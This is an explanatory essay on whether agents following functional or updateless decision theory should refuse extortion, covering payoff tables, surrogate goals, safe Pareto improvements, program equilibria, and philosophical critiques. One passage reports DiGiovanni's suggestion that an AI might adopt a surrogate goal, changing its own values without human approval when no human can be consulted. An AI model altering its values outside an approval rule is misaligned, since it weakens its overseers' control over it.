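| The two-equilibrium game | 67% | 5 | about 37 | 100 |
| The baron and the countess | 91% | 10 | about 18 | 100 |
| Alice and Bob | 33% | $1,000 | about $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | 99.9% | $1,000 | about $2,000 | $1,000,000 |

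The rule helps most when carrying out the threat would cost the extortioner far more than she demands. In Mechanical Blackmail, she risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so the target can pay 99.9% of the time and still make extortion unprofitable. Paying this often also makes the target much less vulnerable to her mistakes. Outright refusal beats always paying only if refusers receive a letter less than 0.1% as often as those who always pay. Paying just below the limit beats always paying if it reduces the frequency of letters by more than about 50%.

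The rule helps much less against Alice, who can destroy $10,000 for $500. It doesn't help at all against someone who can do harm for free, because the limit is zero when C is zero, and the target must always refuse. Samin also recommends always refusing when the target knows nothing about the extortioner's payoffs.

A target that knows the payoffs only roughly needs a margin for error. If the target in Mechanical Blackmail paid only 99% of the time, each threat would cost the extortioner about $9,000 on average, which would deter her even if the target had misjudged her costs somewhat. But the target's average loss per threat would rise from about $2,000 to about $11,000.

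The rule also assumes that a rejection is final. Suppose a proposer offers $1 and, if the responder rejects it, offers $5. The responder accepts the $1 about 5/9 of the time, so the proposer averages 5/9 × $9 + 4/9 × $5 = $7.22, more than the $5 she would get by offering $5 at the start. To prevent this, the responder could refuse to consider any later offer, but it would then miss good deals when the proposer had an honest reason to improve her terms. An extortioner who can repeat her threat creates the same difficulty.

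### What if she commits before learning the policy?

Samin commented on DiGiovanni's agenda that he expected smart agents following logical decision theories to use this rule to solve the problem. He argued that an extortioner who knows that a target follows the rule has no reason to threaten it, and that if she commits to a threat anyway, the target usually gives in. DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that the threat would be a mistake once she knew the target's policy, and that she might have committed before knowing it because she expected a different one.

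The numbers support his objection. A target that yields just under two-thirds of the time makes each threat slightly unprofitable, so an extortioner who threatens it by mistake loses almost nothing. Suppose she can't tell such targets from others that always yield. If 10% of her targets always yield, threatening everyone earns her about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 per target. To deter her, her targets must yield less than two-thirds of the time on average. If half of them always yield, the rest must yield less than a third of the time. Targets that always refuse deter her more strongly. If 10% always yield and 90% always refuse, she loses 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 per target.

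DiGiovanni argued in 2023 that a policy of insisting on fair terms solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the other side observes the policy and makes its best response. He doubts that agents can count on the other side to respond this way. The target avoids letting its policy depend on the extortioner's so that she won't exploit it, and she may be doing the same.

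He also doubts that nearly every agent will adopt the policy. If an agent's choice were linked to everyone else's by subjunctive dependence, choosing fair terms would mean that the others chose them too. But two agents can both accept FDT without being copies of each other, since they can still model a situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. They may also have to bargain before they are capable enough to settle on the best way of reasoning.

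Defenders of refusal can answer that if the extortioner committed because she expected targets to yield, the policy of refusal still covers her threat, just as it covers agents that imitate boulders. Udell, whom DiGiovanni quotes, makes the related point that an agent that binds itself before it understands why doing so is useful can beat a refuser only by accident.

But an extortioner can apply the same reasoning to the target. She may reason that the target adopted a policy of refusal because it expected extortioners to back down, so she should adopt a policy of never backing down. DiGiovanni makes the same point about bargaining. An agent may reason that it should make a modest demand because the other side has committed to refusing high ones, but the other side may equally reason that it should accept a high demand because the agent has committed to making one.

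### What could favor one side?

Refusal wins only if something outside the symmetrical argument favors it. For example, targets might have more reason than extortioners to cooperate with one another, and potential targets could agree to refuse together, but extortioners also benefit from one another's stubbornness.

DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be less common than fair ones, because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. Humans seem to have evolved a preference for equal treatment for this reason. He warns that AIs with very different values might still think the risk of conflict is worth taking.

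Third parties like the archduke could punish extortioners or refuse to deal with them. But this raises the same question, since the archduke has to commit to shooting the baron, and the baron might commit to ignoring him.

The payoffs can favor the extortioner. In the two-equilibrium game, she loses 10 in a clash and the target loses 100, so she can take more risks than the target can. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, both sides lose about the same amount. The target also gains nothing from a policy of refusal when nobody is making threats. If targets stopped maintaining the policy, and more than two-thirds of them came to yield, threats would become profitable again.

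None of these considerations shows that extortioners will always back down. Yudkowsky is more confident, partly because he expects superintelligences to find a way to avoid wasting resources on conflict. The argument would be easier to assess if we could derive the outcome of such games from a formal theory.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Since a policy of refusal might fail, some researchers have looked for ways to reduce the damage when an extortioner carries out her threat. One such method is a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that an agent gives its successor so that extortioners will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about.

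Suppose the target in the two-equilibrium game is an AI. It builds a successor that shares its values but also cares about a particular brick, and minds the brick being smashed slightly more than the harm of 100. If smashing the brick costs the extortioner 9.9, slightly less than the 10 the real harm would cost her, she will threaten the brick instead. The successor is as likely to yield as before. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses 9.9 and the target's original values lose nothing.

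| | Target yields | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of real harm | 5, −5 | −10, −100 |
| Threat to smash the brick | 5, −5 | −9.9, 0 |

*Payoffs to the extortioner, then to the target by its original values.*

The successor has to take threats to the brick as seriously as real ones. If it ignored them, the extortioner would go back to threatening real harm. If it yielded more readily, it would invite more threats. If the extortioner lost only 2 by smashing the brick, and the successor yielded just as often as before, the extortioner would profit whenever the chance of yielding was above 2/7, or about 29%, instead of two-thirds. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda avoids this by having the successor respond to a surrogate threat exactly as it would to a real threat that would lose the extortioner the same amount if carried out.

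According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a more general theory of what they call safe Pareto improvements.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. Let s be the agents' original strategies, f(s) the changed ones, and uᵢ the payoff to agent i. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

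uᵢ(f(s)) ≥ uᵢ(s)

for every agent i and every s under consideration. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They can make the same demands as before and clash as often as before, but the clashes do less damage.

Another example is a simulated war. Two AIs agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to reach an agreement, they simulate the war they would have fought and abide by its result. In a related example from DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values, and one demands 50% while the other demands 80%. Under their original strategies, one of them would set off a doomsday device if the talks failed. After changing their strategies, they still struggle for control, but without the device.

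### Will agents agree to safer conflicts?

A change that would benefit everyone can still fail if agents expect others to take advantage of it. DiGiovanni illustrated this in 2023 with an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky. When two bargainers disagree about what is fair, each lists fallback outcomes that get steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. If one bargainer thinks the fair outcome gives both sides 100, its first fallback might give itself 98 and the other side 99, and its second might give them 96 and 98. The two lists should have an outcome in common, and neither side gains by holding out, since every fallback gives it less than the fair outcome.

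DiGiovanni imagines a friendly AI offering this procedure to Clippy, an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Clippy declines because it is confident that the friendly AI would otherwise back down, and it suspects that the friendly AI will demand more if the procedure makes conflict less harmful. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined, which is hard to verify.

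In his 2026 agenda, he therefore looks for conditions under which agents would choose to take part. One is that an agent should make the same demands whether or not the other side participates. A stricter condition is that these should also be the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not participate. Suppose an AI demands 60% whatever the other side does, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected no protection from a damaging conflict. It meets only the weaker condition. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

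Agents could also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and fight over which one to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can avoid this problem under certain assumptions, using a method that leaves each agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely. The assumptions include that agents commit simultaneously and can verify how the others would have responded to different commitments. An extortioner who commits first, or whose reasoning nobody can inspect, may not satisfy them.

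Even finding out whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give efficient methods for some cases and prove others NP-hard, which means no known method solves them efficiently in general.

A reader of the 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out for themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably would, but worries that people or earlier AIs could rule out surrogate goals first. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human.

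*Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for testing whether current AI models make or recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni's informal impression is that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when he gives them plenty of background material.

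## Has the argument been proved formally?

Soares and Fallenstein have derived refusal formally, but only for an extortioner whose behavior the problem specifies. They assume a researcher who predicts perfectly and attacks only a program that would pay. Two broader claims still rest on examples: that FDT does best in every fair problem, and that capable extortioners will leave its followers alone.

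Samin proposed that targets yield just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. One commenter asked whether he could formalize a version of LDT that mathematically implies this. Samin answered that he would be moderately surprised if UDT or FDT preferred another policy, but he gave no derivation. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party, about a year earlier, that this was an open problem. That recollection is hearsay, though it fits what Yudkowsky has conceded in print.

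### Who draws the graph?

Soares and Fallenstein describe two ways of formalizing UDT. Like the FDT formula, the first uses a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, but the agent sets the output of its procedure to a whole policy instead of a single act.

In Mechanical Blackmail, the result depends on whether the graph includes an arrow from the target's procedure to the extortioner's prediction. With the arrow, setting the output to "refuse" prevents the letter. Without it, the letter has the same probability q whatever the target does. Paying then has an expected cost of q × $1,000 and refusing q × $1,000,000, so an FDT agent pays. Drawing the arrow assumes that the prediction depends on the target's procedure, and a target facing a real extortioner would have to find out whether it does.

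An agent with a detailed model of the world has to work out which molecules in it are running the agent's own algorithm, and this is hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it would recognize a copy written in another programming language or disguised on purpose. Recognizing exact copies wouldn't be enough. They imagine an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph would make the opponent's action depend on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness, but they have no general method for constructing it. The same problem arises when an extortioner has a rough model of her target.

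Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and works out what would be the case if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so they give the agent the graph as an input. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl showed how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for subjunctive dependence and think finding one may be the largest open problem for FDT.

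A target and an extortioner who both use FDT could also draw conflicting graphs. Each would draw an arrow from its own procedure to the other's decision, and so treat the other as the one who responds. FDT's formula can be applied to either graph and provides no basis for choosing between them.

### Searching for proofs

The second formalization needs no graph. Let A() be the agent's algorithm, which returns a policy, and E() a program that describes the environment and returns an outcome. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o, it goes through its policies and looks for a proof that

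A() = π → E() = o,

meaning that if the algorithm returns policy π, outcome o occurs. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this to Retro Blackmail, where the outcomes are losing nothing, $100 million or $150 million:

1. The agent tries to prove that it loses nothing if it pays. There is no such proof, because the researcher would foresee the payment and release the virus.
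2. It tries to prove that it loses nothing if it refuses. The researcher's copy of the algorithm would refuse too, so he would not release the virus. The proof exists, and the agent refuses.

E() includes how the researcher responds. Suppose it instead describes an extortioner who has committed to threatening the target whatever its policy, with a demand of 5 and a harm of 100. The same algorithm can't prove that any policy loses nothing, but it can prove that yielding loses 5, so it yields. It can derive the right response to either extortioner once somebody has specified which one the target faces.

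A game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev has the same structure. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human remembers only that UDT is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent foresees the 9 and writes 1. Under Samin's rule, the agent would write 1 slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so that the human averaged a little under $5. But the algorithm cannot arrive at that rule, because once the agent takes the 9 as given, its best reply is to write 1.

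The algorithm also needs an imaginary device that can tell whether a search will ever end, because it would otherwise have to search forever to establish that no proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not to build a practical program. Peano arithmetic may also be too weak to supply the proofs if the extortioner is also searching for proofs about the target.

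Chance events are harder to handle. Suppose the extortioner in Mechanical Blackmail mistakenly threatens 0.09% of the targets that would refuse. A target that refuses may lose nothing or $1,000,000, and it can't prove which. It can prove that paying costs $1,000, so it pays, even though refusing costs only $900 on average. A programmer could make E() return average losses instead, but would then have to supply the probabilities.

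An even worse fault arises because, in standard logic, a false statement implies every statement. If a program always refuses, Peano arithmetic can prove that it never pays, and therefore also that if it pays, it loses nothing. Someone who uses the algorithm to find the best policy for this program, with "pay" first on the list, will get the answer "pay".

The algorithm avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself, according to a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that Soares and Fallenstein report. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could then prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, so it would choose the policy, which is a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the algorithm picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. Soares and Fallenstein still doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what would happen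 if an agent chose differently.

### What a theory of logical counterfactuals would have to supply

A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to specify which other facts change along with a supposed output and which stay the same. Standard logic can't settle this, since anything follows from a contradiction. For example, it doesn't determine whether 6288 + 1049 would be 3160 or still 7337 if 6288 + 1048 were 3159. For a target of extortion, the facts that matter are the extortioner's forecast, her earlier decision to bind herself, and the policies of other targets. Refusing looks much better if all of these change with the target's output than if only the forecast does.

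Ordinary probability doesn't fill the gap, because an agent that is certain it will pay assigns refusing a probability of zero, and conditional probabilities are undefined for events of probability zero. Making the agent slightly uncertain creates a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take its best action only if cosmic rays hit it. If it treats that action as evidence, it concludes that the rays have damaged it and would pay to have itself reset. Similarly, a target that expected to refuse only if damaged would associate refusing with damage.

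Soares and Fallenstein were unsure whether a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals exists. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful and call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if its own output were different. Such questions may be easier, but an extortioner can make her forecast depend on the target in many ways, and the twin prime example doesn't show how to distinguish those ways.

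### Does FDT do best in every fair problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to beat CDT and EDT in all "fair" problems. Informally, a problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to followers of EDT is unfair, because the reward depends on the agent's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor considers only whether the agent takes one box, whatever its reasons.

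In a footnote to "Functional Decision Theory", Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample to their own definition of a fair problem. Somebody has a copy of Fiona, an FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, yet Fiona always matches her copy and loses, while a CDT agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be fairer to compare Fiona's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of itself. But they don't know how to construct the equivalent problem for another theory in every case, or whether one always exists.

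Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know whether FDT is the optimal decision theory, or what "optimal" would mean formally. They also say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. Even a proof that no such problem exists wouldn't show that FDT agents refuse every extortioner. If an extortioner threatens everybody, and the harm depends only on whether the target pays, the problem is fair and the best policy is to pay.

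*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) replaces the informal notion of fairness with exact assumptions. It proves that a theory called PDT is optimal among all decision theories if the agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads to. The second assumption resembles fairness, but it seems to exclude predictors, which respond to an agent's decision theory before the agent acts. The same theorem ranks CDT above EDT, although EDT agents earn much more in Newcomb's problem. The theorem therefore doesn't seem to cover the kind of problem that the case for refusal depends on.

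Some writers reject wealth as the test of rational choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends taking both boxes, as CDT recommends. It sets out a series of problems leading from the smoking lesion to Newcomb's problem and asks at which step CDT's critics begin to disagree. In one of these problems, the lesion affects the agent's decision rule instead of its desires. If CDT is right throughout the series, a proof that FDT agents end up richer would not show that their choices are rational.

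Simulations can compare decision theories without settling what rationality is. To make FDT more concrete, Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, made it compete directly with other theories in a simulated population. He reports that it also performs well on classical problems in game theory, but he makes no claim about threats in his summary of the results. A simulation could test the claim about extortion if some of its agents could commit to threats, but the programmer would still have to decide which agents can predict which others.

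### Acts, policies and more than one letter

The FDT formula picks single acts. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks whole policies, but they set it aside because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Extortion always involves at least two agents, so the difference may matter there.

The difference didn't matter in Mechanical Blackmail, where only one kind of letter could arrive. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the letter is red or blue, and that the extortioner starts her program if she predicts that the target would pay after receiving a letter of at least one color.

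| The target pays for | Average loss |
|---|---|
| both colors | $1,000 |
| one color | $500,500 |
| neither color | $0 |

An agent that chooses a whole policy refuses both letters, but one that considers each letter separately may pay for both. When it considers the red letter, it may assume that it would pay for a blue one. Refusing the red letter then wouldn't stop the extortioner and would cost $1,000,000 half the time, so the agent pays. It reasons the same way about the blue letter. Dai fixed this kind of fault in UDT 1.1. A graph that linked the agent's two answers would also fix it, but whoever drew the graph would have to know to include the link.

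### Programs that read each other's code

Another approach is to study both sides at once. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

Researchers have used such games to derive cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) contains a derivation for FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Let P mean that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, and □P that P is provable. FairBot's code guarantees □P → P. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove □P → P can also prove P, so the two copies cooperate.

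The same theorem can make extortion succeed. Suppose the extortioner's program threatens if it can prove that the target will yield, and the target's program yields if it can prove that the extortioner will threaten. Let T mean that the extortioner threatens and Y mean that the target yields.

1. □(T and Y) → □T and □Y. A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
2. □Y → T, and □T → Y. This is how the two programs work.
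3. □(T and Y) → (T and Y). This follows from the first two steps.
4. T and Y. This follows from step 3 by Löb's theorem.

The target would have done better by submitting a program that always refuses. The table lists the payoffs for different programs in the game with two equilibria, with the extortioner's payoff first.

| Extortioner's program | Target's program | Payoffs | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
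| threatens if it can prove the target will yield | always refuses | 0, 0 | yes |
| threatens if it can prove the target will yield | yields if it can prove she will threaten | 5, −5 | no |
| always threatens | yields if it can prove she will threaten | 5, −5 | yes |
| always threatens | always refuses | −10, −100 | no |

Letting programs read each other therefore doesn't rule out extortion. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove a general result that explains why. If a game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, the players can reproduce it by submitting programs that ignore their opponent and always take the same action. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other's action won't change in response. The extortion game has two such equilibria, one with a successful threat and one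 without a threat, so both remain equilibria when programs can read each other. The same is true if the programs have only partial information about each other, since these programs don't use it.

There may be many more equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) covers programs that simulate each other. In two-player games, these programs can sustain a broad class of outcomes that the players couldn't both improve on, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself. Here the extortioner can guarantee herself 0, and the target can guarantee itself −5. So the result seems to allow an equilibrium in which the extortioner threatens 40% of the time and the target always yields, which gives her an average of 2 and the target −2.

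Players can't tell from a list of equilibria which one to expect. According to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), earlier work on program games concentrates on equilibria and doesn't study how players fail to coordinate on one. The last row of the table shows such a failure, where each player has chosen its part of a different equilibrium.

### How much depends on the prior?

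A UDT agent compares policies using its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. Suppose a target knows that any extortioner it meets will demand 5 and threaten a harm of 100, but doesn't know whether 1% or 60% of extortioners are unresponsive. The rest predict perfectly and threaten only targets that would yield.

| Prior chance that 60% are unresponsive | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from yielding | Better policy |
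|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.95 | 5 | refuse |
| 10% | 6.9 | 5 | yield |

The better policy changes when this prior chance reaches about 6.8%, so two targets with almost the same beliefs can both apply UDT correctly and do opposite things.

Suppose the target in the first row refuses and receives a threat. Updating on the threat would make it about 76% confident that most extortioners are unresponsive. A UDT agent still refuses, because it has already taken this possibility into account. If its prior was badly wrong, it will keep losing money in a world where yielding would have been cheaper. It could choose a policy that responds to evidence, such as yielding after seeing many extortioners punish refusers. But the prior also determines how much evidence is enough, and extortioners would have a reason to fake that evidence.

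Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for depending on an agent's prior beliefs about its own actions. FDT avoids this problem because an FDT agent directly sets the output of its decision procedure. The agent still needs a prior about other agents, which the FDT formula takes as an input.

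## Is refusing still rational once the threat is real?

Critics of UDT and FDT can accept that a reputation for refusing is useful. They object that a target that has already received a blackmail letter should pay, however good a policy of refusing looked beforehand. In Mechanical Blackmail, this target loses $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses, and refusing can't undo the threat.

### The case for paying

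Schwarz, who refereed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, describes a case in which Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and is thinking of blackmailing him. If he refused and exposed her as a blackmailer, his secret would come out too, and both would suffer. Donald would rather pay. Stormy knows this, so she blackmails him. She would have left him alone if she had expected him to expose her regardless of the consequences for himself.

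Decision theorists usually conclude that Donald would be better off if he were irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude instead that it is rational for him to expose Stormy, his blackmailer. Schwarz tests their view with a more extreme case, in which you can keep a ruinous secret by paying $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. If you were the kind of person who refuses, you would probably have avoided the threat, but he considers this irrelevant because avoiding it is no longer an option.

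One of Schwarz's readers pointed out that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. But if ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 whenever the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in 100,000 refusers, and Schwarz's argument only requires a blackmailer that accurate.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) turns the objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of what each option would bring should choose the best one. His example, Bomb, has two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.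 The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what it does.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes the bomb. The general rule for refusing, r × H < p × D, still applies even though the dead predictor isn't extorting anyone. Here D is $100, p is 1 and r is 10⁻²⁴, so refusing to pay is the better policy if burning to death is less bad than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill finds this recommendation less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

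### Do FDT agents end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that FDT agents do better than others. Schwarz replies that this depends on which cases one compares. Of two agents that have both received a letter in Mechanical Blackmail, the one that pays ends up $999,000 richer than the one that refuses. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes cases where no letter arrives.

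Schwarz agrees that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should include them. But the engineer could also build a CDT agent that is too proud to submit to blackmail. If Donald would rather bring Stormy down than pay her, exposing her has the best effects by his own standards, and she leaves him alone. In Mechanical Blackmail, a CDT agent would refuse if defying the extortioner were worth more than $999,000 to it.

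A commenter objects that this changes the agent's goals to make up for a fault in its strategy. Pride is also a crude substitute, because a CDT agent that proud would defy even unresponsive extortioners. Refusing doesn't deter them, and an FDT agent would pay. To avoid this, the engineer would have to make the agent proud only towards extortioners who act on predictions, which comes close to building FDT's policy into its preferences.

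Schwarz also describes a case in which an FDT agent does worse over its whole life. Someone knows that having children would make them miserable, and has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, they would probably not exist, and they would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none. A commenter calls the comparison unfair because the CDT agent's existence doesn't depend on the right answer in the same way. The FDT agent still makes itself miserable to secure an existence it already has, much as a refuser accepts a loss to prevent a letter that has already arrived.

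### Could a refuser be holding the letter at all?

A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that if the extortioner predicts perfectly, the objection describes an impossible case, since a target that will refuse can't have received the letter. The commenter cites Soares's view that agents get what they want by making bad outcomes contradictory. On this view, a target that would refuse makes the letter's arrival contradictory.

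Schwarz answers that the predictors in his cases make mistakes, so refusers sometimes receive letters. The reply that this is impossible applies only to extortioners who never make mistakes, and no target could be sure it was facing one.

One of Schwarz's readers quotes a LessWrong user who argues that a target who would refuse probably exists only as a hypothetical person in the extortioner's reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein suggested a similar view of the letter. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

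But suppose the extortioner predicts people by running conscious copies of them, so that the target can't tell whether it is a copy. A commenter on MacAskill's post shows that even this may not justify refusing. If the target is a copy, the simulation ends as soon as it answers, so its answer makes no difference to it. If it is the original, refusing costs it $1,000,000. A target that cares only about whoever is now reading the letter should therefore pay. The commenter observes that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". The commenter thinks this is acceptable in a theory for AI systems, which need not have selfish values, but a problem in a theory for humans, who plausibly have them.

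### Losing a good bet

Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's post, accepts that a refuser sometimes loses. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favor, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. He thinks a policy should be judged by how well it does under the problem's stated probabilities, before the agent observes anything. He adds that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it. Agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and Demski wants to count all the times they find it empty and save $100.

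MacAskill criticized this test with a sandwich example. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. You should obviously choose hummus, though avocado looked better beforehand. Demski answers that the best policy beforehand was to choose whichever you turned out to prefer. A UDT agent therefore doesn't ignore evidence in ordinary cases. It departs from normal practice only in cases like Bomb, where its response to an observation affects how likely that observation was.

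But the gambler complains after his money has gone, whereas the target with the letter still has its $1,000,000 and can keep nearly all of it. A closer comparison is a gambler who bet on credit, lost, and could now walk away without paying or being found out. He may have been right to make the bet, but that doesn't settle whether he should pay. Someone might argue that he should because he gave his word, but the target has not given its word to anyone.

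Demski's reply therefore shows that refusing was the better policy. Schwarz and MacAskill can accept this but deny that an act is rational just because the best policy includes it. MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who wants to win does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. He says one can likewise ask which acts are right, as CDT and EDT do, or which procedure an agent would do best to follow. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly answer the second question but present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT.

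MacAskill prefers what he calls global CDT, which evaluates acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. On this view, Bob should become someone who refuses, if he can do so before Alice makes her prediction. If she threatens him anyway, the right act is to pay. MacAskill sees no contradiction in calling an act irrational and the disposition behind it rational.

Demski thinks the verdicts on the policy and the act should agree. A CDT agent that could choose how to make its later decisions would often choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This adds to the argument that refusers do better on average, because it gives a reason to judge policies and acts by the same standard. But it will persuade only someone who thinks a rational agent's later acts must match what it would have chosen in advance, which the critics deny.

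### Forecasts that don't model the target

MacAskill also argues that it is often unclear what FDT recommends. Suppose an extortioner threatens everyone from a certain town because most people there pay. She knows nothing else about them, so her forecast that a target will pay doesn't depend on any model of how that target decides. An FDT agent from the town would apparently have to treat the link between its choice and her forecast as mere correlation, and so pay.

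Demski suggests that this agent's choice might still be weakly linked to the town's reputation, because whatever would make it refuse might make some of its neighbors refuse too. But a link that weak would justify refusing only if the demand were nearly as large as the harm.

MacAskill then imagines a series of cases in which a simple regularity gradually becomes a full prediction. If each extortioner modeled the target slightly better than the one before, an FDT agent would pay the first and refuse the last, so a tiny change somewhere in between would reverse its choice. Demski replies that any theory that compares expected values has such tipping points. That seems right, but MacAskill's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running.

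He illustrates this with a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country and different things if it means "negative", and nothing inside the foreign calculator settles which it means. Similarly, whether an extortioner has run the target's procedure may depend on how one interprets her computer. Demski replies that he needs facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering, but he admits that nobody has a satisfactory account of those facts.

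### Gauthier on keeping commitments

Philosophers debated this long before FDT. From 1975 onwards, David Gauthier defended the idea that it can be rational to carry out an intention because it was rational to form it. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A wealthy scholar will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking gains you nothing, and Kavka thinks it can't be rational to drink. But if you know this in advance, you can't form the intention, so you don't get the money.

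Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. He proposes that an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment. A day's illness with $1,000,000 is better than good health without the money, so drinking passes this test.

Carrying out a single threat normally fails this test. If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button leaves Alice $500 worse off than if she had never threatened him. She therefore shouldn't press it, and if she knows she wouldn't, she can't sincerely make the threat. A single refusal also fails, because a target who has received the letter would have paid and lost far less if it hadn't committed to refusing.

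Gauthier had earlier held a view much closer to UDT, under which an agent carries out any commitment that was worth making given the odds when it was made. In his example, if two farmers help each other with the harvest, the first gets a payoff of 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If he works alone, he gets 5.

The farmer's neighbor has to help first and trust him to return the help later, which he will do only if the farmer promises to return it even when the exchange turns out badly for the farmer. A farmer who always keeps his word averages 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, while one who would keep it only when the exchange goes well for him gets no help and ends up with 5.

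On Gauthier's earlier view, an unlucky farmer keeps his word even though he would have done better never to give it. By 1994 Gauthier thought that such an agent ignores what it has since learned, which is that its plan has failed. He still allowed an agent to carry out a commitment that made it worse off, if doing so was part of a wider policy that left it better off overall than having no policy. He mentions a policy of resisting threats but doesn't develop it.

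Suppose a target known to give in would face N demands over its lifetime, and a policy of refusal would prevent all but one of them. Giving in to them all would lose the target N × D, and refusing would lose it H, so refusing passes his test if N × D > H.

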